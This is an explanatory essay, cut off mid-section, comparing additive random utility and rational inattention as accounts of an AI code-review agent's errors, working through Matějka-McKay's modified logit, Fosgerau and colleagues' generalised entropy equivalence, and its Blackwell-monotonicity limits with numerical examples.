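# Can choice data tell an AI agent with limited information from one with noisy utility?

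## Random utility, costly information and the data that bear on them

Additive random utility and rational inattention are two theories of why a decision maker sometimes picks a worse option. In an additive random utility model, which econometricians have used since the 1970s to study choices among a few distinct options, the decision maker knows what each option is worth, but a random shock to each value sometimes leads it to choose a worse one. In rational inattention, which the economist Christopher Sims developed around the turn of the century, the decision maker has steady values and could in principle find out which option is better, but finding out takes effort. It acts on whatever it has learned and is sometimes wrong. Either theory could describe an AI agent, and someone who sees only the agent's choices may have trouble telling which one does.

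Suppose an AI agent reviews code changes, half of them sound and half faulty, and must accept or reject each one. It earns 1 for accepting a sound change or rejecting a faulty one, and 0 otherwise. Over many thousands of reviews, it accepts 73.1% of the sound changes and rejects 73.1% of the faulty ones. Perhaps it did not read far enough to find the bugs in the faulty changes it accepted, which would make it a limited-information agent, one with fixed preferences but imperfect knowledge of the facts. Or perhaps it is a noisy-utility agent, which recognised every faulty change as faulty but accepted some because random noise in its valuations made accepting look better at the moment of choice.

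### Why the source of the errors matters

An engineer who wants fewer bad merges needs to know whether the agent has limited information or noisy utility. A limited-information agent should improve if the engineer attaches test logs, splits large changes into small ones or gives the agent more time to read, because each of these makes the facts easier to learn. A noisy-utility agent already knows the facts, so more logs may not help it. The engineer would do better to work on how it values the options or how it turns those values into a decision.

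The two explanations can also lead the engineer to very different conclusions about what the agent cares about. Suppose nobody knows how much the agent values a correct decision. If it is a noisy-utility agent, its error rate reflects that value relative to the size of the noise, and an agent that cared ten times as much would almost never be wrong with the same noise. But if the agent has a hard limit on how much it can learn about each change, and that limit allows 73.1% accuracy, it makes the same errors whether a correct decision is worth 1 to it or 1,000. Its mistakes are then not evidence that it cares little about faulty code.

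Block and Marschak (1959), in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*, saw the same difficulty in human choices. A man who sometimes picks one object and sometimes another may have trouble perceiving how they differ, or he may perceive the difference perfectly and find them almost equally desirable. Block and Marschak called these causes perceptibility and desirability, and thought separating them could matter for predicting what people do when only one changes. They conceded that their data, which recorded how often people choose each option from each set, could not separate the two. Caplin (2016), in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*, builds a review of the field on that concession. Someone who buys an orange when an apple is also on offer may prefer oranges or may never have noticed the apple, and the purchase record is the same in both cases.

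### Recording choices state by state

Caplin's remedy is a richer record called *state-dependent choice data*, which gives the probability that the agent chooses each option in each state, for a given menu, prior and set of payoffs. The *state* is the fact about the world that determines each option's payoff; in the code review, it is whether the change is sound or faulty. The *prior* is the probability of each state before the agent looks, here one half each. The *menu* is the set of available options, here accept and reject. Each *payoff* depends on the option and the state; accepting has a payoff of 1 when the change is sound and 0 when it is faulty. The code reviewer's data fit in a small table.

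| State | Prior | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.269 |
| Faulty | 0.5 | 0.269 | 0.731 |
| Average over states | | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows the *unconditional choice probabilities*, or how often the agent chooses each option when the states are pooled. This row is nearly useless on its own, because a perfect reviewer and one that tossed a coin without opening the file would both accept half of these changes. The rows above it are needed to tell the two reviewers apart.

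To fill in those rows, someone has to know the true state of each change. This is easy in a laboratory, where the experimenter sets the state. To test a code reviewer, an engineer could plant the bugs. Psychologists collected data of this form long before economists took an interest. Caplin traces the practice to Ernst Weber's work in the 1830s, in which subjects judged which of two weights was heavier and the experimenter knew the answer.

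A less obvious part of the design is that it separates options from their payoffs. Much of the older theory treated an "alternative" as a thing with a utility attached. But the payoff from accepting a code change depends on the change, and an agent may know that it can accept without knowing what the payoff would be. Caplin regards this separation as essential to any model of attention.

### Additive random utility

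In an additive random utility model the agent picks the option with the highest sum of a fixed value and a random shock,

u(i) = v(i) + ε(i),

where v(i) is the value of option i and ε(i) is its shock. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2017), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, set out the usual technical conditions. The shocks have finite means and a continuous joint distribution that covers every possible combination of numbers, and this distribution does not depend on the values v. The shocks to different options may be correlated. Because they can take any size, every option with a finite value has some chance of being the best after the shocks arrive, and so the agent chooses each of them at least occasionally.

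The best-known special case is the multinomial logit model. It assumes that the shocks are independent across options and follow the type 1 extreme value distribution, a skewed bell curve that statisticians use for the largest of many random draws. The probability of choosing option i is then

exp(v(i)) divided by the sum of exp(v(j)) over all options j.

Suppose the code reviewer's values equal its payoffs, which are 1 for the correct decision and 0 for the wrong one. The agent decides correctly whenever the shock to the wrong option minus the shock to the right one is less than 1. The difference between two independent extreme value shocks follows a logistic distribution, so the probability of a correct decision is e/(1 + e), or about 0.731.

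The only reason to assume that the noise has an extreme value distribution is convenience. Matějka and McKay, in *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, remark that nobody has given a clear economic or psychological reason why it should take that form. If the difference between the shocks were normal instead, a standard deviation of about 1.62 would also give an accuracy of 73.1%. An analyst who assumes a shape for the noise can calculate its amount from one accuracy figure, but cannot use that figure to test the assumed shape.

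Econometricians often attach a different meaning to the shock. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (Kristensen and Zhu, 2026) describes the standard use of these models, in which the decision maker knows the payoffs fully and faces no randomness. The shock is the part of the payoff that the researcher cannot see. On that reading, a commuter who takes the slow train has made no mistake, since she may have had a reason the researcher cannot see, such as a friend on board. That reading fits the code reviewer poorly, because the engineer set the payoffs at 1 and 0, and accepting a faulty change is an error by that standard. For a noisy-utility agent, the shock is noise inside the agent, drawn afresh at each decision. The mathematics is the same under either meaning.

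### Rational inattention

Sims (2003), in *Implications of rational inattention*, proposed that a person's actions can depend on the world only through a communication channel of finite capacity, as Claude Shannon defined it in information theory. For example, readers act on far less economic news than a newspaper prints because their own capacity is limited. Sims (2006), in *Rational Inattention*, stressed that a person with limited capacity chooses what kind of uncertainty to be left with, as well as how much. Older models of imperfect information usually fix the form of the signal, for instance as the truth plus normally distributed noise. A rationally inattentive agent can instead choose any signal, including one that is very precise about one matter and uninformative about another, and the theory subtracts from its utility an amount that grows with how much the signal reduces its uncertainty.

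The usual measure of that reduction is *mutual information*. The entropy of a set of states with probabilities p is minus the sum of p log p. It is zero when one state is certain and highest when all are equally likely. Mutual information is the entropy of the agent's beliefs before it looks, minus the average entropy of its beliefs afterwards. Each unit of mutual information lowers the agent's payoff by λ. In Matějka and McKay's interpretation, the agent learns by asking yes-or-no questions, each of which lowers its payoff by the same amount. If it asks them in the most efficient order, its total loss is proportional to the mutual information.

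The agent's problem has two stages. It first chooses a signal, weighing better decisions against the cost of the information, and then takes the option with the highest expected payoff given that signal. Matějka and McKay show that the two stages reduce to one. An agent that distinguished two signals but did the same thing after both would have incurred a cost for information it didn't use, so the best plan uses at most one signal per option. The code reviewer, for example, needs only two signals, "accept" and "reject". The cost of information is then the mutual information between the state and the chosen option, which an outsider can compute from state-dependent choice data and the prior without seeing the signals.

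The code review can be solved by hand. If the agent aims for accuracy p in both states, its expected payoff is p and the information it needs is log 2 + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), with natural logarithms. At λ = 1, the payoff and the information cost compare as follows:

| Accuracy | Information needed | Payoff minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.600 | 0.020 | 0.580 |
| 0.731 | 0.111 | 0.620 |
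| 0.900 | 0.368 | 0.532 |
| 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.307 |

A small increase in p, the probability of a correct choice, raises the expected payoff by the same amount and costs λ log(p/(1 − p)) per unit. This marginal cost is close to zero when the agent is nearly guessing and grows without limit as p approaches 1. The agent stops acquiring information where the marginal cost reaches 1. At λ = 1, log(p/(1 − p)) = 1, so p is again e/(1 + e) = 0.731. The agent has then acquired 0.111 nats of information, or 0.16 of a bit, while certainty would require a full bit.

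For any finite menu and any prior, Matějka and McKay prove a general formula. Write P(i) for the unconditional choice probability of option i and v(i, s) for its payoff in state s. The probability that the agent chooses i in state s is

P(i) exp(v(i, s)/λ) divided by the sum of P(j) exp(v(j, s)/λ) over all options j.

This *modified logit formula* is the multinomial logit with each option weighted by how good it looked before the agent learned anything. An option that looked very attractive beforehand keeps a fairly high probability of being chosen even in states where it is a poor choice. Engh (2026) has since rederived the formula from optimal transport theory and extended it to arbitrary sets of options.

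The weights P(i) are averages of the probabilities that the formula gives, so the agent's plan appears on both sides. Matějka and McKay solve this by showing that the right weights maximise the prior average of λ times the logarithm of the formula's denominator. For the code reviewer at λ = 1, this quantity is ½ log(qe + 1 − q) + ½ log(q + (1 − q)e), where q is the weight on accepting. It is symmetric in q and 1 − q and peaks at q = 1/2, where it equals 0.620, the best figure in the table above. With equal weights, the P terms cancel and the formula reduces to plain logit.

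Matějka and McKay prove that this cancellation happens whenever the options sometimes pay different amounts and are interchangeable in the prior, meaning that swapping their labels would not change the agent's beliefs. Accept and reject meet these conditions because the odds are even and the payoffs mirror each other. A limited-information agent and a logit noisy-utility agent therefore produce identical tables of choices, and the engineer could not tell them apart by collecting more reviews of the same kind.

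Raising the stakes does not distinguish the two agents either. If the engineer pays 2 for a correct decision, the limited-information agent learns more, and its accuracy rises to e²/(1 + e²), or 88.1%. The logit agent with unchanged noise also rises to 88.1%, because the same shocks overturn a gap of 2 less often. Halving λ at the old payoffs takes the limited-information agent to 88.1% as well, since only the ratio of payoff to λ enters the formula. An agent with a hard cap on its information, as in Sims's original framing, would stay at 73.1% when the stakes rise, so unchanged accuracy would be evidence against both of the other agents.

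*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021) defends the assumption that an agent optimises over all conceivable signals as an "as-if" model. It argues that the model fits best where information is plentiful and the decision recurs, because the agent can then learn from experience a good way of looking. An HR manager with hundreds of CVs a day, for example, learns which lines to read. The model fits sudden one-off emergencies less well. The paper also treats mutual information as a good benchmark rather than a law, and regards the free and optimal choice of what to learn as central to the theory. By this reasoning, an AI agent that reviews code all day is a reasonable candidate for the model, though whether its inspection is optimal is an empirical question.

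### Fixed values and values that move with context

Outside the symmetric case, the weights in the modified logit formula no longer cancel. Fosgerau and colleagues set λ = 1 and move the weight into the exponent, so that each option has the value v(i, s) + log P(i). The limited-information agent then chooses exactly like a logit noisy-utility agent whose value for each option has shifted by log P(i). Their main theorem extends this correspondence well beyond logit.

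An example from Maćkowiak and colleagues shows how the shift could mislead. An employer decides whether to hire an applicant of unknown quality or keep a fallback of known value. If applicants are equally likely to be better or worse than the fallback by any given amount, hiring follows plain logit. If the employer expects applicants from some group to be better than the fallback, the employer's best way of allocating attention makes hiring them more likely at every level of true quality. In the paper's illustration, an advantage of 0.35 in the group's expected quality adds a bias equivalent to about another 0.5. An analyst who assumed the employer had noisy utility would attribute that 0.5 to a taste for the group beyond what its members produce. It actually arises because the employer is saving attention, and it would change if the employer's expectations did.

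The shift log P(i) depends on the prior, the menu, the payoffs and the cost of information. Whether it counts as a departure from random utility depends on which noisy-utility agent the analyst means, and discussions often conflate two of them.

One agent has fixed values and fixed noise. The value it attaches to an option depends only on what that option pays in the current state, and its shocks always come from the same distribution. If the engineer cleans up the supply of code so that only one change in ten is faulty, the agent should still accept 26.9% of the faulty changes, because it recognises each one as faulty and its values and noise are the same as before. If, with enough data, the figure clearly moves to 40%, the agent does not have fixed values and fixed noise.

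The other noisy-utility agent may have new values in every context, so this test cannot rule it out. The analyst can conclude that when faulty changes are rare, the agent values rejecting one only 0.41 more than accepting it, down from 1. The model can fit any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, because if each option's value in each state is the logarithm of its observed probability, logit reproduces the data exactly. Since it can fit any such result afterward, it predicts none in advance. To make it testable, the analyst must specify beforehand how values may change, for instance that they may depend on the menu but not on the prior.

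The distinction also explains how two seemingly contradictory results can both be right. Matějka and McKay conclude that no random utility model can always describe a rationally inattentive agent, because adding an option to the menu can make the agent more likely to choose an existing one. Fosgerau and colleagues conclude that each rational inattention model in their class has a matching additive random utility model. The impossibility result holds the values fixed while the menu changes. The equivalence result applies to one choice problem at a time, and its matching values contain the unconditional choice probabilities, which may differ in the next problem.

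The limited-information theory also has to be constrained. An analyst who lets λ vary between experiments, or who assumes whatever prior fits best, can reconcile the theory with much of the evidence that would otherwise count against it. Kristensen and Zhu study what a researcher can recover when the agent's prior is unknown and possibly wrong. They find that when agents also differ in ways the researcher cannot see, choices don't identify the prior without further assumptions about how far it is from the truth. For the code reviewer, the engineer can at least set the odds and the payoffs and tell the agent what they are.

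## How generalised entropy costs reproduce any additive random utility model

The code reviewer's two explanations coincide because logistic noise happens to match mutual information. Fosgerau and colleagues use an example about food to show why an analyst might need other pairings. A consumer chooses among a pineapple, a mango and a piece of cheesecake. In one state, all three are worth 1 to her, and she chooses them 26.7%, 26.7% and 46.5% of the time. In the other state, the pineapple is worth only 0.9, and the figures become 19.8%, 32.6% and 47.6%. Most of the choices that the pineapple loses go to the mango, as one might expect because both are tropical fruits. The odds of choosing mango over cheesecake rise from 0.57 to 0.68, although neither has changed in value.

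A limited-information agent whose cost is mutual information can't choose like this. In the modified logit formula, the odds between two options depend only on their own payoffs and their unconditional choice probabilities, which here are the same in both states. The underlying property is called independence of irrelevant alternatives: the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on the menu or how good it is. A noisy-utility agent doesn't have to satisfy this restriction, because the shocks to the two fruits can be correlated. So either the consumer's choices are evidence against limited information, or the cost of information needs a different form. Fosgerau and colleagues pursued the second possibility by looking for a cost to match each distribution of noise.

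### From noise to entropy

The construction begins with the noisy-utility agent. Its *surplus function* is the average value, shock included, of the option it picks:

W(v) = E max over i of (v(i) + ε(i)).

If the value of option i rises by a tiny amount, the surplus rises by that amount when the agent picks i and doesn't change otherwise. The slope of W with respect to v(i) is therefore the probability of choosing i, a result known as the Williams-Daly-Zachary theorem. For the logit model, with the shocks shifted so that their mean is zero, W(v) is the logarithm of the sum of exp(v(j)) over all options j. The code reviewer's values of 1 and 0 give a surplus of log(e + 1), or 1.313, and the slope with respect to the better option's value is 0.731, the probability that the reviewer chooses it.

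The next step replaces this function of values with a function of probabilities, its *convex conjugate*:

W*(q) = max over v of [sum of q(i)v(i) − W(v)].

The maximum occurs where the slopes of W equal q, at the values that would make the noisy-utility agent choose with probabilities q. At those values, the sum of q(i)v(i) is the average value of the chosen option without its shock, and W(v) is the same average with the shock. Subtracting the first from the second gives −W*(q), the average shock to the option the agent chooses. Fosgerau and colleagues call −W* a *generalised entropy*. In the code review, the surplus of 1.313 consists of 0.731 from making the right decision and 0.582 from favourable shocks, and 0.582 is the Shannon entropy of the probabilities 0.731 and 0.269.

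An explicit formula needs one more function, the *generator* S. Take any probabilities q, find values v that produce them, and subtract the surplus:

log S_i(q) = v(i) − W(v).

Adding the same number to every value raises W by that number too, so it makes no difference which of the possible sets of values one picks. (Fosgerau and colleagues reach the same S by taking the gradient of exp(W) and inverting it.) Averaging log S_i(q) with weights q(i) gives W*(q), and so

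generalised entropy of q = −(sum of q(i) log S_i(q)).

In the logit model, v(i) − W(v) is log q(i), so the generator returns each probability unchanged and the formula is Shannon's. In other models, S_i(q) also depends on the probabilities of the other options, which is how the entropy reflects the correlation between two fruits.

Different noise distributions give different entropies. If the difference between the code reviewer's two shocks is normal with a standard deviation of 1.62, the generalised entropy of the probabilities p and 1 − p is 1.62 times the height of the standard normal curve at the point with a share p of the area to its left. At p = 0.731 this is 0.536, while the Shannon entropy is 0.582.

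The conjugate also works in reverse. W(v) is the largest value of

sum of q(i)v(i) + generalised entropy of q

over all probabilities q, and the agent's actual choice probabilities are the ones that attain it. A noisy-utility agent therefore behaves as if it had no shocks at all and chose its probabilities on purpose, giving up some average value in return for more generalised entropy. Hofbauer and Sandholm had proved in 2002 that every additive random utility model has some deterministic representation of this kind. Fosgerau and colleagues added the explicit formula in terms of S, which the rest of the argument needs.

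### From entropy to a cost of information

Now turn to the limited-information agent. In each state s it chooses option i with probability p(i, s), and P(i) is again its unconditional choice probability. Its cost is

generalised entropy of P − average over states of the generalised entropy of p(s).

Fosgerau and colleagues named this cost *Bregman information* in the published 2020 article. A Bregman divergence is the gap between a convex function and its tangent. The cost is the average divergence of each state's choice probabilities from P, with W* as the convex function. It is zero when the agent's choice probabilities are the same in every state and positive otherwise. With Shannon entropy, the cost is mutual information, and the code reviewer's cost is 0.693 − 0.582, or 0.111, as before. With the normal version, it is 0.648 − 0.536, or 0.112, and an agent with this cost also chooses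 an accuracy of 73.1%.

The agent maximises its average payoff minus the cost, with payoffs measured in units that set λ to 1. The theorem is that its choice probabilities in state s are those of the noisy-utility agent with values

v(i, s) + log S_i(P).

A short proof uses the tangent again. Let p be the agent's best plan and P its average, and leave out any option it never chooses. The cost enters the agent's objective partly through minus the generalised entropy of the average choice probabilities, which is a convex function and so never falls below its tangent at P. For a plan with average P′, that tangent has the value of the sum of P′(i) log S_i(P). Replacing the convex term by its tangent gives a lower bound on what any plan achieves:

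average over states of [sum of p′(i, s)(v(i, s) + log S_i(P)) + generalised entropy of p′(s)].

The bound is exact for the best plan. It also splits into a separate problem for each state, which is the problem the noisy-utility agent solves with log S_i(P) added to its values. The best plan must therefore match the noisy-utility probabilities in every state. Otherwise, switching to them would raise the bound and so achieve more than the best plan, which is impossible. Fosgerau and colleagues obtain the same formula from first-order conditions.

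The theorem is substantive because the shift log S_i(P) is the same in every state. One number for each option accounts for the effect of limited information in all states, whereas a logit model that can fit any positive choice probabilities needs new values for each state.

The other direction starts from a noisy-utility agent. Averaging its choice probabilities over the prior gives P, and subtracting log S_i(P) from its values in each state gives the payoffs of a limited-information agent. By construction, the noisy-utility probabilities then satisfy the formula. For the consumer with the fruit, when both states are equally likely, P is 23.3%, 29.7% and 47.1%. Fosgerau and colleagues calculate shifts of −0.80, −0.75 and −0.75. The matching limited-information consumer gets 1.75 from the mango and the cheesecake, and 1.80 or 1.70 from the pineapple, depending on the state.

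These are not the example's original payoffs. Under those, the pineapple was worth 1 or 0.9 and the mango was always worth 1, so a limited-information consumer would never choose the pineapple, because she could take a mango without learning anything and never do worse. The theorem pairs each noisy-utility agent with a limited-information agent that may have quite different payoffs. The code reviewer is a special case because the shifts for accept and reject are equal and cancel. So when an engineer has set the payoffs and the agent cares only about them, choice data can distinguish the two agents in more cases than the paper's title suggests.

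### Where the reverse direction needs a condition

The September 2017 draft by Fosgerau and colleagues ends the reverse argument once it shows that the noisy-utility probabilities satisfy the formula. But the formula is a first-order condition, so a plan can satisfy it without being optimal. The draft proves that the cost is convex among plans with the same unconditional choice probabilities. This makes the constructed plan the best of those plans, but it doesn't rule out a better plan with different unconditional probabilities.

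With heavy-tailed noise, the construction can give a limited-information agent that would do better to learn nothing. Suppose the difference between two options' shocks follows a Student's t distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has a finite mean and meets the draft's other conditions. The generalised entropy is then the square root of 2p(1 − p), where p is the probability of choosing the first option. Suppose also that the noisy-utility agent values the first option 1 less than the second in one state and 5 less in the other, and that the states are equally likely. It chooses the first option 21.1% of the time in the first state and 1.9% in the other. The construction gives a limited-information agent for which the first option is worth 0.706 more than the second in the first state and 3.294 less in the other. Choosing like the noisy-utility agent would gain it 0.043 on average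 over always taking the second option, but the information cost would be 0.066, so it does better to take the second option every time.

So "any additive random utility model" needs a qualification in this direction. With two options, the construction works if the responsiveness of choice to value, written as a function of the choice probability p, is concave. Logistic noise gives p(1 − p), which curves downwards everywhere, and normal noise gives a similar curve. For the t distribution, the function curves upwards near 0 and 1, and rare choices like those in the example fall in these regions. Nested logit, the many-option model that Fosgerau and colleagues use in their examples, meets the corresponding condition, so the construction works for it.

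### An example with two nests

In a nested logit model, the analyst sorts the options into groups called nests, and options in the same nest have correlated shocks. A parameter ζ between 0 and 1 governs the correlation. At ζ = 1 the shocks are independent and the model is plain logit, while as ζ approaches 0 the options in a nest become perfect substitutes. The generator is

S_i(q) = q(i)^ζ × Q(i)^(1 − ζ),

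where Q(i) is the total probability of the nest that contains option i. The fruit example puts the pineapple and the mango in one nest with ζ = 0.2 and leaves the cheesecake by itself.

When all nests have the same ζ, the information cost equals the mutual information between the state and the chosen nest, plus ζ times the further information in the choice of an option within the nest. With ζ = 0.5, information used to choose an option within a nest therefore adds half as much to the information cost as the same amount of information used to choose the nest. Fosgerau and colleagues describe this as a spillover. A shopper who looks at one vegetable in a supermarket learns something about the freshness of the others, and an animal that spots a predator at one grazing site learns something about the sites nearby.

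The larger example has five options, whose payoffs are drawn independently from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Options 1, 2 and 3 form one nest, and options 4 and 5 form the other. Before the agent learns anything, all five options are equally likely to be the best, so any difference in how often it chooses them comes from the cost of information.

| | Logit (ζ = 1) | Nested logit (ζ = 0.5) |
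|---|---|---|
| Average probability of options 1, 2 and 3, each | 0.200 | 0.221 |
| Average probability of options 4 and 5, each | 0.200 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation of those probabilities | 0.060 | 0.116 and 0.081 |
| How often the agent chooses the best option | 28.3% | 35.5% |

The agent favours the larger nest because it can easily compare three options there instead of two. An analyst who took it for a noisy-utility agent would have to attribute this pattern to the agent's values. The shift log S_i(P) is −0.96 for the first three options and −1.43 for the other two, so the matching noisy-utility agent adds about 0.47 to the payoff of each option in the larger nest, relative to those in the smaller one. That bonus is large for payoffs that run from 0 to 1, and it doesn't reflect the limited-information agent's preferences.

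Fosgerau and colleagues call the gap between 28.3% and 35.5% surprisingly large and take it as a reason to look beyond Shannon entropy. Some of the gap arises because the comparison changes the level of the information cost as well as its structure. The nested cost discounts part of the information, so for any given plan it is never higher than mutual information and usually lower. We would expect an agent facing a lower cost to find the best option more often.

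### From a general equivalence to one given prior

The scope of the result narrowed between the first drafts and the published article. The abstract of the September 2017 draft states that, with costs from generalised entropies, the choice probabilities "in any rational inattention model" are observationally equivalent to those of some additive random utility model, and vice versa. A December 2017 revision keeps nearly the same abstract, but its main proposition fixes the prior and restricts the match to options that the agent sometimes chooses. In the 2020 abstract, Fosgerau and colleagues also limit the result to "one given prior over states".

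This limit was already in the first draft, whose proposition states only that for every prior there is a matching model. This is much weaker than the claim that one model matches at every prior. A reader who saw only the early abstract could easily have taken away the stronger claim.

According to the 2020 abstract, the matching random utility model summarises the agent's prior information in "a constant vector of utilities". This vector, log S(P), is constant only across the states of one problem. Like the logit shift log P(i), it generally changes with the prior, the menu and the payoffs. A new menu also changes the generator S, because it then takes a different list of options as input.

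Even if a noisy-utility model fits one set of reviews perfectly, an engineer can't rely on it to predict reviews of a batch of code with different prior odds. If the agent in fact has limited information, the fitted values contain log S(P) for the old prior, so predictions that reuse them will generally be wrong. To correct the predictions, the engineer would have to solve the limited-information problem again at the new odds, and the noisy-utility model would then only be a way to write down that solution.

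The early abstract's "any rational inattention model" was too broad in another way. Fosgerau and colleagues acknowledge that some information costs lie outside their class, such as one built from the sum of the logarithms of the choice probabilities. An agent with such a cost would not choose like a noisy-utility agent whose values are its payoffs plus constants. The result does extend to populations in one direction. Because it holds for each individual, a population of limited-information agents, each with its own payoffs, can match a population of noisy-utility agents with different values, as in the mixed logit models common in applied work.

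### Whether the cost is a cost of information

So far, the argument has treated Bregman information as a cost of learning because of its position in the formula. The September 2017 draft supported this with two properties. The cost is zero when choices are independent of the state, and it is convex for given unconditional choice probabilities, but neither property guarantees that the cost rises as the agent learns more.

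Cheng and Kim (2026) study that requirement in *On the Monotonicity of Information Measures*. An *experiment* is a table that gives the probability of each signal in each state. To *garble* an experiment is to replace its signals at random, by a rule that doesn't depend on the state, as when a clerk misfiles a fixed share of test results. Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another if garbling the first can produce the second. He proved that this holds exactly when every decision maker does at least as well with the first, whatever the decision. A cost is *Blackwell monotone* if it is never lower for a more informative experiment. Mutual information has this property. A cost without it is hard to interpret as the cost of information, since an agent can always throw information away.

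Cheng and Kim show that merely relabelling the signals can change Bregman information, because the generator S need not treat them symmetrically. They also show that garbling an experiment can raise its cost under the nested logit generator.

The failure appears in a variant of the code review where the agent can accept a change through a web form or from the command line, but can reject only through the web form. One nest contains the two web form actions and the other contains the command line, with ζ = 0.5 and even odds. The agent first splits its acceptances equally between the two channels, then sends them all through the command line, and finally still sends them all through the command line but reviews less accurately.

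| | Accepts a sound change (web form, command line) | Accepts a faulty change (web form, command line) | Accuracy | Bregman information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptances split | 40%, 40% | 10%, 10% | 80% | 0.128 |
| Command line only | 0%, 80% | 0%, 20% | 80% | 0.193 |
| Command line only, less accurate | 0%, 75% | 0%, 25% | 75% | 0.131 |

The agent knows the same amount about the code in the first two rows. Its cost rises by half in the second row because its choice of channel now reveals its verdict, and the formula gives full weight to information revealed by the choice of nest. In the third row the agent knows less than in the first, but its cost is still higher.

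An agent that really acquired information could run the review in the first row at a cost of 0.128 and then send every acceptance through the command line at no further cost. Its true cost for the second row is therefore at most 0.128, and it might not follow the plan that maximises payoff minus Bregman information. In *Modeling information acquisition*, Bloedel, Denti and Pomatto (2026) conclude from Cheng and Kim's result that the framework of Fosgerau and colleagues cannot in general be read as a model of information acquisition. The framework describes an agent that chooses its probabilities directly and finds some patterns of choice more costly than others. The cost might reflect, for instance, the effort of controlling its own actions.

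Fosgerau and colleagues had seen part of the problem. In Matějka and McKay's model, signals can be identified with actions without losing anything. The December 2017 revision attributes this to the symmetry of Shannon entropy and concedes that it no longer holds when the entropy isn't symmetric. Fosgerau and colleagues still thought the asymmetry worth having, because it lets the model produce patterns like the consumer's switch from pineapple to mango. That is reasonable for their purpose, which was to produce realistic choice probabilities, but an engineer who wants to know whether an agent failed to learn something needs the property that asymmetry removes.

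The objection is more serious for some noise distributions than for others. It doesn't affect logit, because logit's cost, mutual information, is Blackwell monotone. With two options and normal noise, the cost also meets the conditions that Cheng and Kim prove sufficient when the number of signals is fixed: it doesn't depend on labels, it is convex, and it never rises when the agent replaces one signal with the other some of the time. So the original code reviewer, with its two actions, could be a genuine learner even if its errors follow a normal curve. The learning interpretation fails for nested logit, the example Fosgerau and colleagues chose to show what their generalisation adds.

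### Costs that do measure information

Bloedel and colleagues instead start with a family of costs that respect information and ask what choices follow. Their cost, *f-information*, compares the signal distributions in the different states with a common reference distribution α. Each signal's probability in each state is divided by its probability under α, and a convex function f turns the signal's list of ratios into a number. The function f is never negative and is zero when all the ratios are 1. The cost is the smallest value that the α-weighted average of these numbers can take as α varies. If signals have the same distribution in every state, α can match it and the cost is zero. The further apart the distributions are, the worse the best α fits them and the higher the cost.

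This cost is Blackwell monotone. If someone garbles an experiment, applying the same garbling to α gives a reference distribution for the new experiment, and the average can't rise because f is convex. Mutual information belongs to this family, and its best α is the vector of unconditional choice probabilities. The family also includes the *posterior-separable* costs, which assign a cost to each belief the agent might end up with and average these costs. Most alternatives to mutual information in the literature are posterior-separable.

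The best plan under f-information has a form that resembles the modified logit formula. The simplest version, *Csiszár information*, applies one convex function φ to each state's ratio and averages over the prior. The probability of choosing action a in state s is then

α(a) × g(v(a, s) − m(s)),

where m(s) is the number that makes the probabilities in state s add up to 1, and g is the slope of φ's convex conjugate. Under mutual information g is the exponential function, which gives the modified logit formula back. In general, α(a) is no longer how often the agent chooses a, and Bloedel and colleagues interpret it as the action's salience.

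The link to random utility is *additive perturbed utility*, a generalisation of logit that Fudenberg, Iijima and Strzalecki introduced in 2015. In this model, an agent chooses its probabilities to maximise average value minus a separate penalty for each option's probability. In symmetric problems, where the options are interchangeable under the prior, Csiszár information and additive perturbed utility make the same predictions. In other problems, the two differ by α, which depends on the whole problem much as log S(P) does.

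For the symmetric code review, φ can be a constant times (x − 1)², where x is the ratio. The cost of accuracy p is then proportional to (2p − 1)². Suppose the constant is set so that the agent is right 73.1% of the time when a correct decision pays 1. If the payoff doubles, accuracy rises to 96.2%. Agents with the mutual information cost or the cost that matches normal noise can have the same 73.1% accuracy at the first payoff, but doubling it raises their accuracy to only 88.1% and 89.1%. Bloedel and colleagues show that sensitivity to stakes depends on how sharply the conjugate of φ curves, which they measure with the Arrow-Pratt coefficient, an economic measure of risk aversion. The freedom to vary this sensitivity is useful because people in perceptual experiments often respond less to incentives than mutual information predicts.

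With a mutual information cost, states matter only through their payoffs, so two bugs that lead to the same payoffs are equally hard to tell from working code, even if one is a missing bracket and the other a rare timing error. Bloedel and colleagues propose a cost called *Nested Shannon entropy*, in which the analyst groups similar states. The agent first learns which group contains the true state, then learns about the states within it. They relate the resulting choices to nested logit and, in a special case, to mixed logit. The cost remains posterior-separable and Blackwell monotone.

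The nests here group states, such as kinds of bug, whereas those of Fosgerau and colleagues group options, such as ways of submitting a verdict. Grouping states describes what is hard to learn, but grouping options can raise the cost of a verdict depending on where the agent enters it. Bloedel and colleagues do not claim that their costs cover every additive random utility model. For a model outside the known links, even if Bregman information matches its choices exactly, we don't know whether any agent that learns in Blackwell's sense would make the same choices.

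## Changing the odds and the difficulty of the states

Because the match between the two agents holds for one prior at a time, the engineer can try to tell them apart by changing the prior. Suppose 60% of the code changes are now sound instead of 50%, the engineer tells the agent so, and the payoffs stay the same. A noisy-utility agent with fixed values and fixed noise still accepts 73.1% of the sound changes and rejects 73.1% of the faulty ones. A limited-information agent isn't sure whether a change is sound, so it uses the new odds to help it guess.

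### The code reviewer at 60% and 80%

The limited-information agent's response is easiest to work out from its beliefs. Let b be the probability it gives to a change being sound once it has finished looking. It then takes the better option and expects to earn the larger of b and 1 − b. With a mutual information cost and λ = 1, its expected payoff minus its cost is the average of

N(b) = the larger of b and 1 − b, plus the entropy of b

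over the beliefs it might end up with, minus the entropy of the prior, which it can't change. N has two equal peaks of 1.313, at b = 0.269 and b = 0.731. The agent does best if it always ends up at a peak, and its only constraint is that its beliefs must average out to the prior.

At even odds, the agent ends up at each peak half the time. When 60% of changes are sound, it can still end up only at the two peaks, as long as it reaches the upper one more often. If q is the share of changes it accepts, then 0.731q + 0.269(1 − q) = 0.6, so q is 0.716. Out of 1,000 changes, it accepts 716, of which 73.1%, or 524, are sound, so it accepts 87.3% of the 600 sound changes. It rejects the other 284, of which 207 are faulty, so it rejects only 51.8% of the 400 faulty changes.

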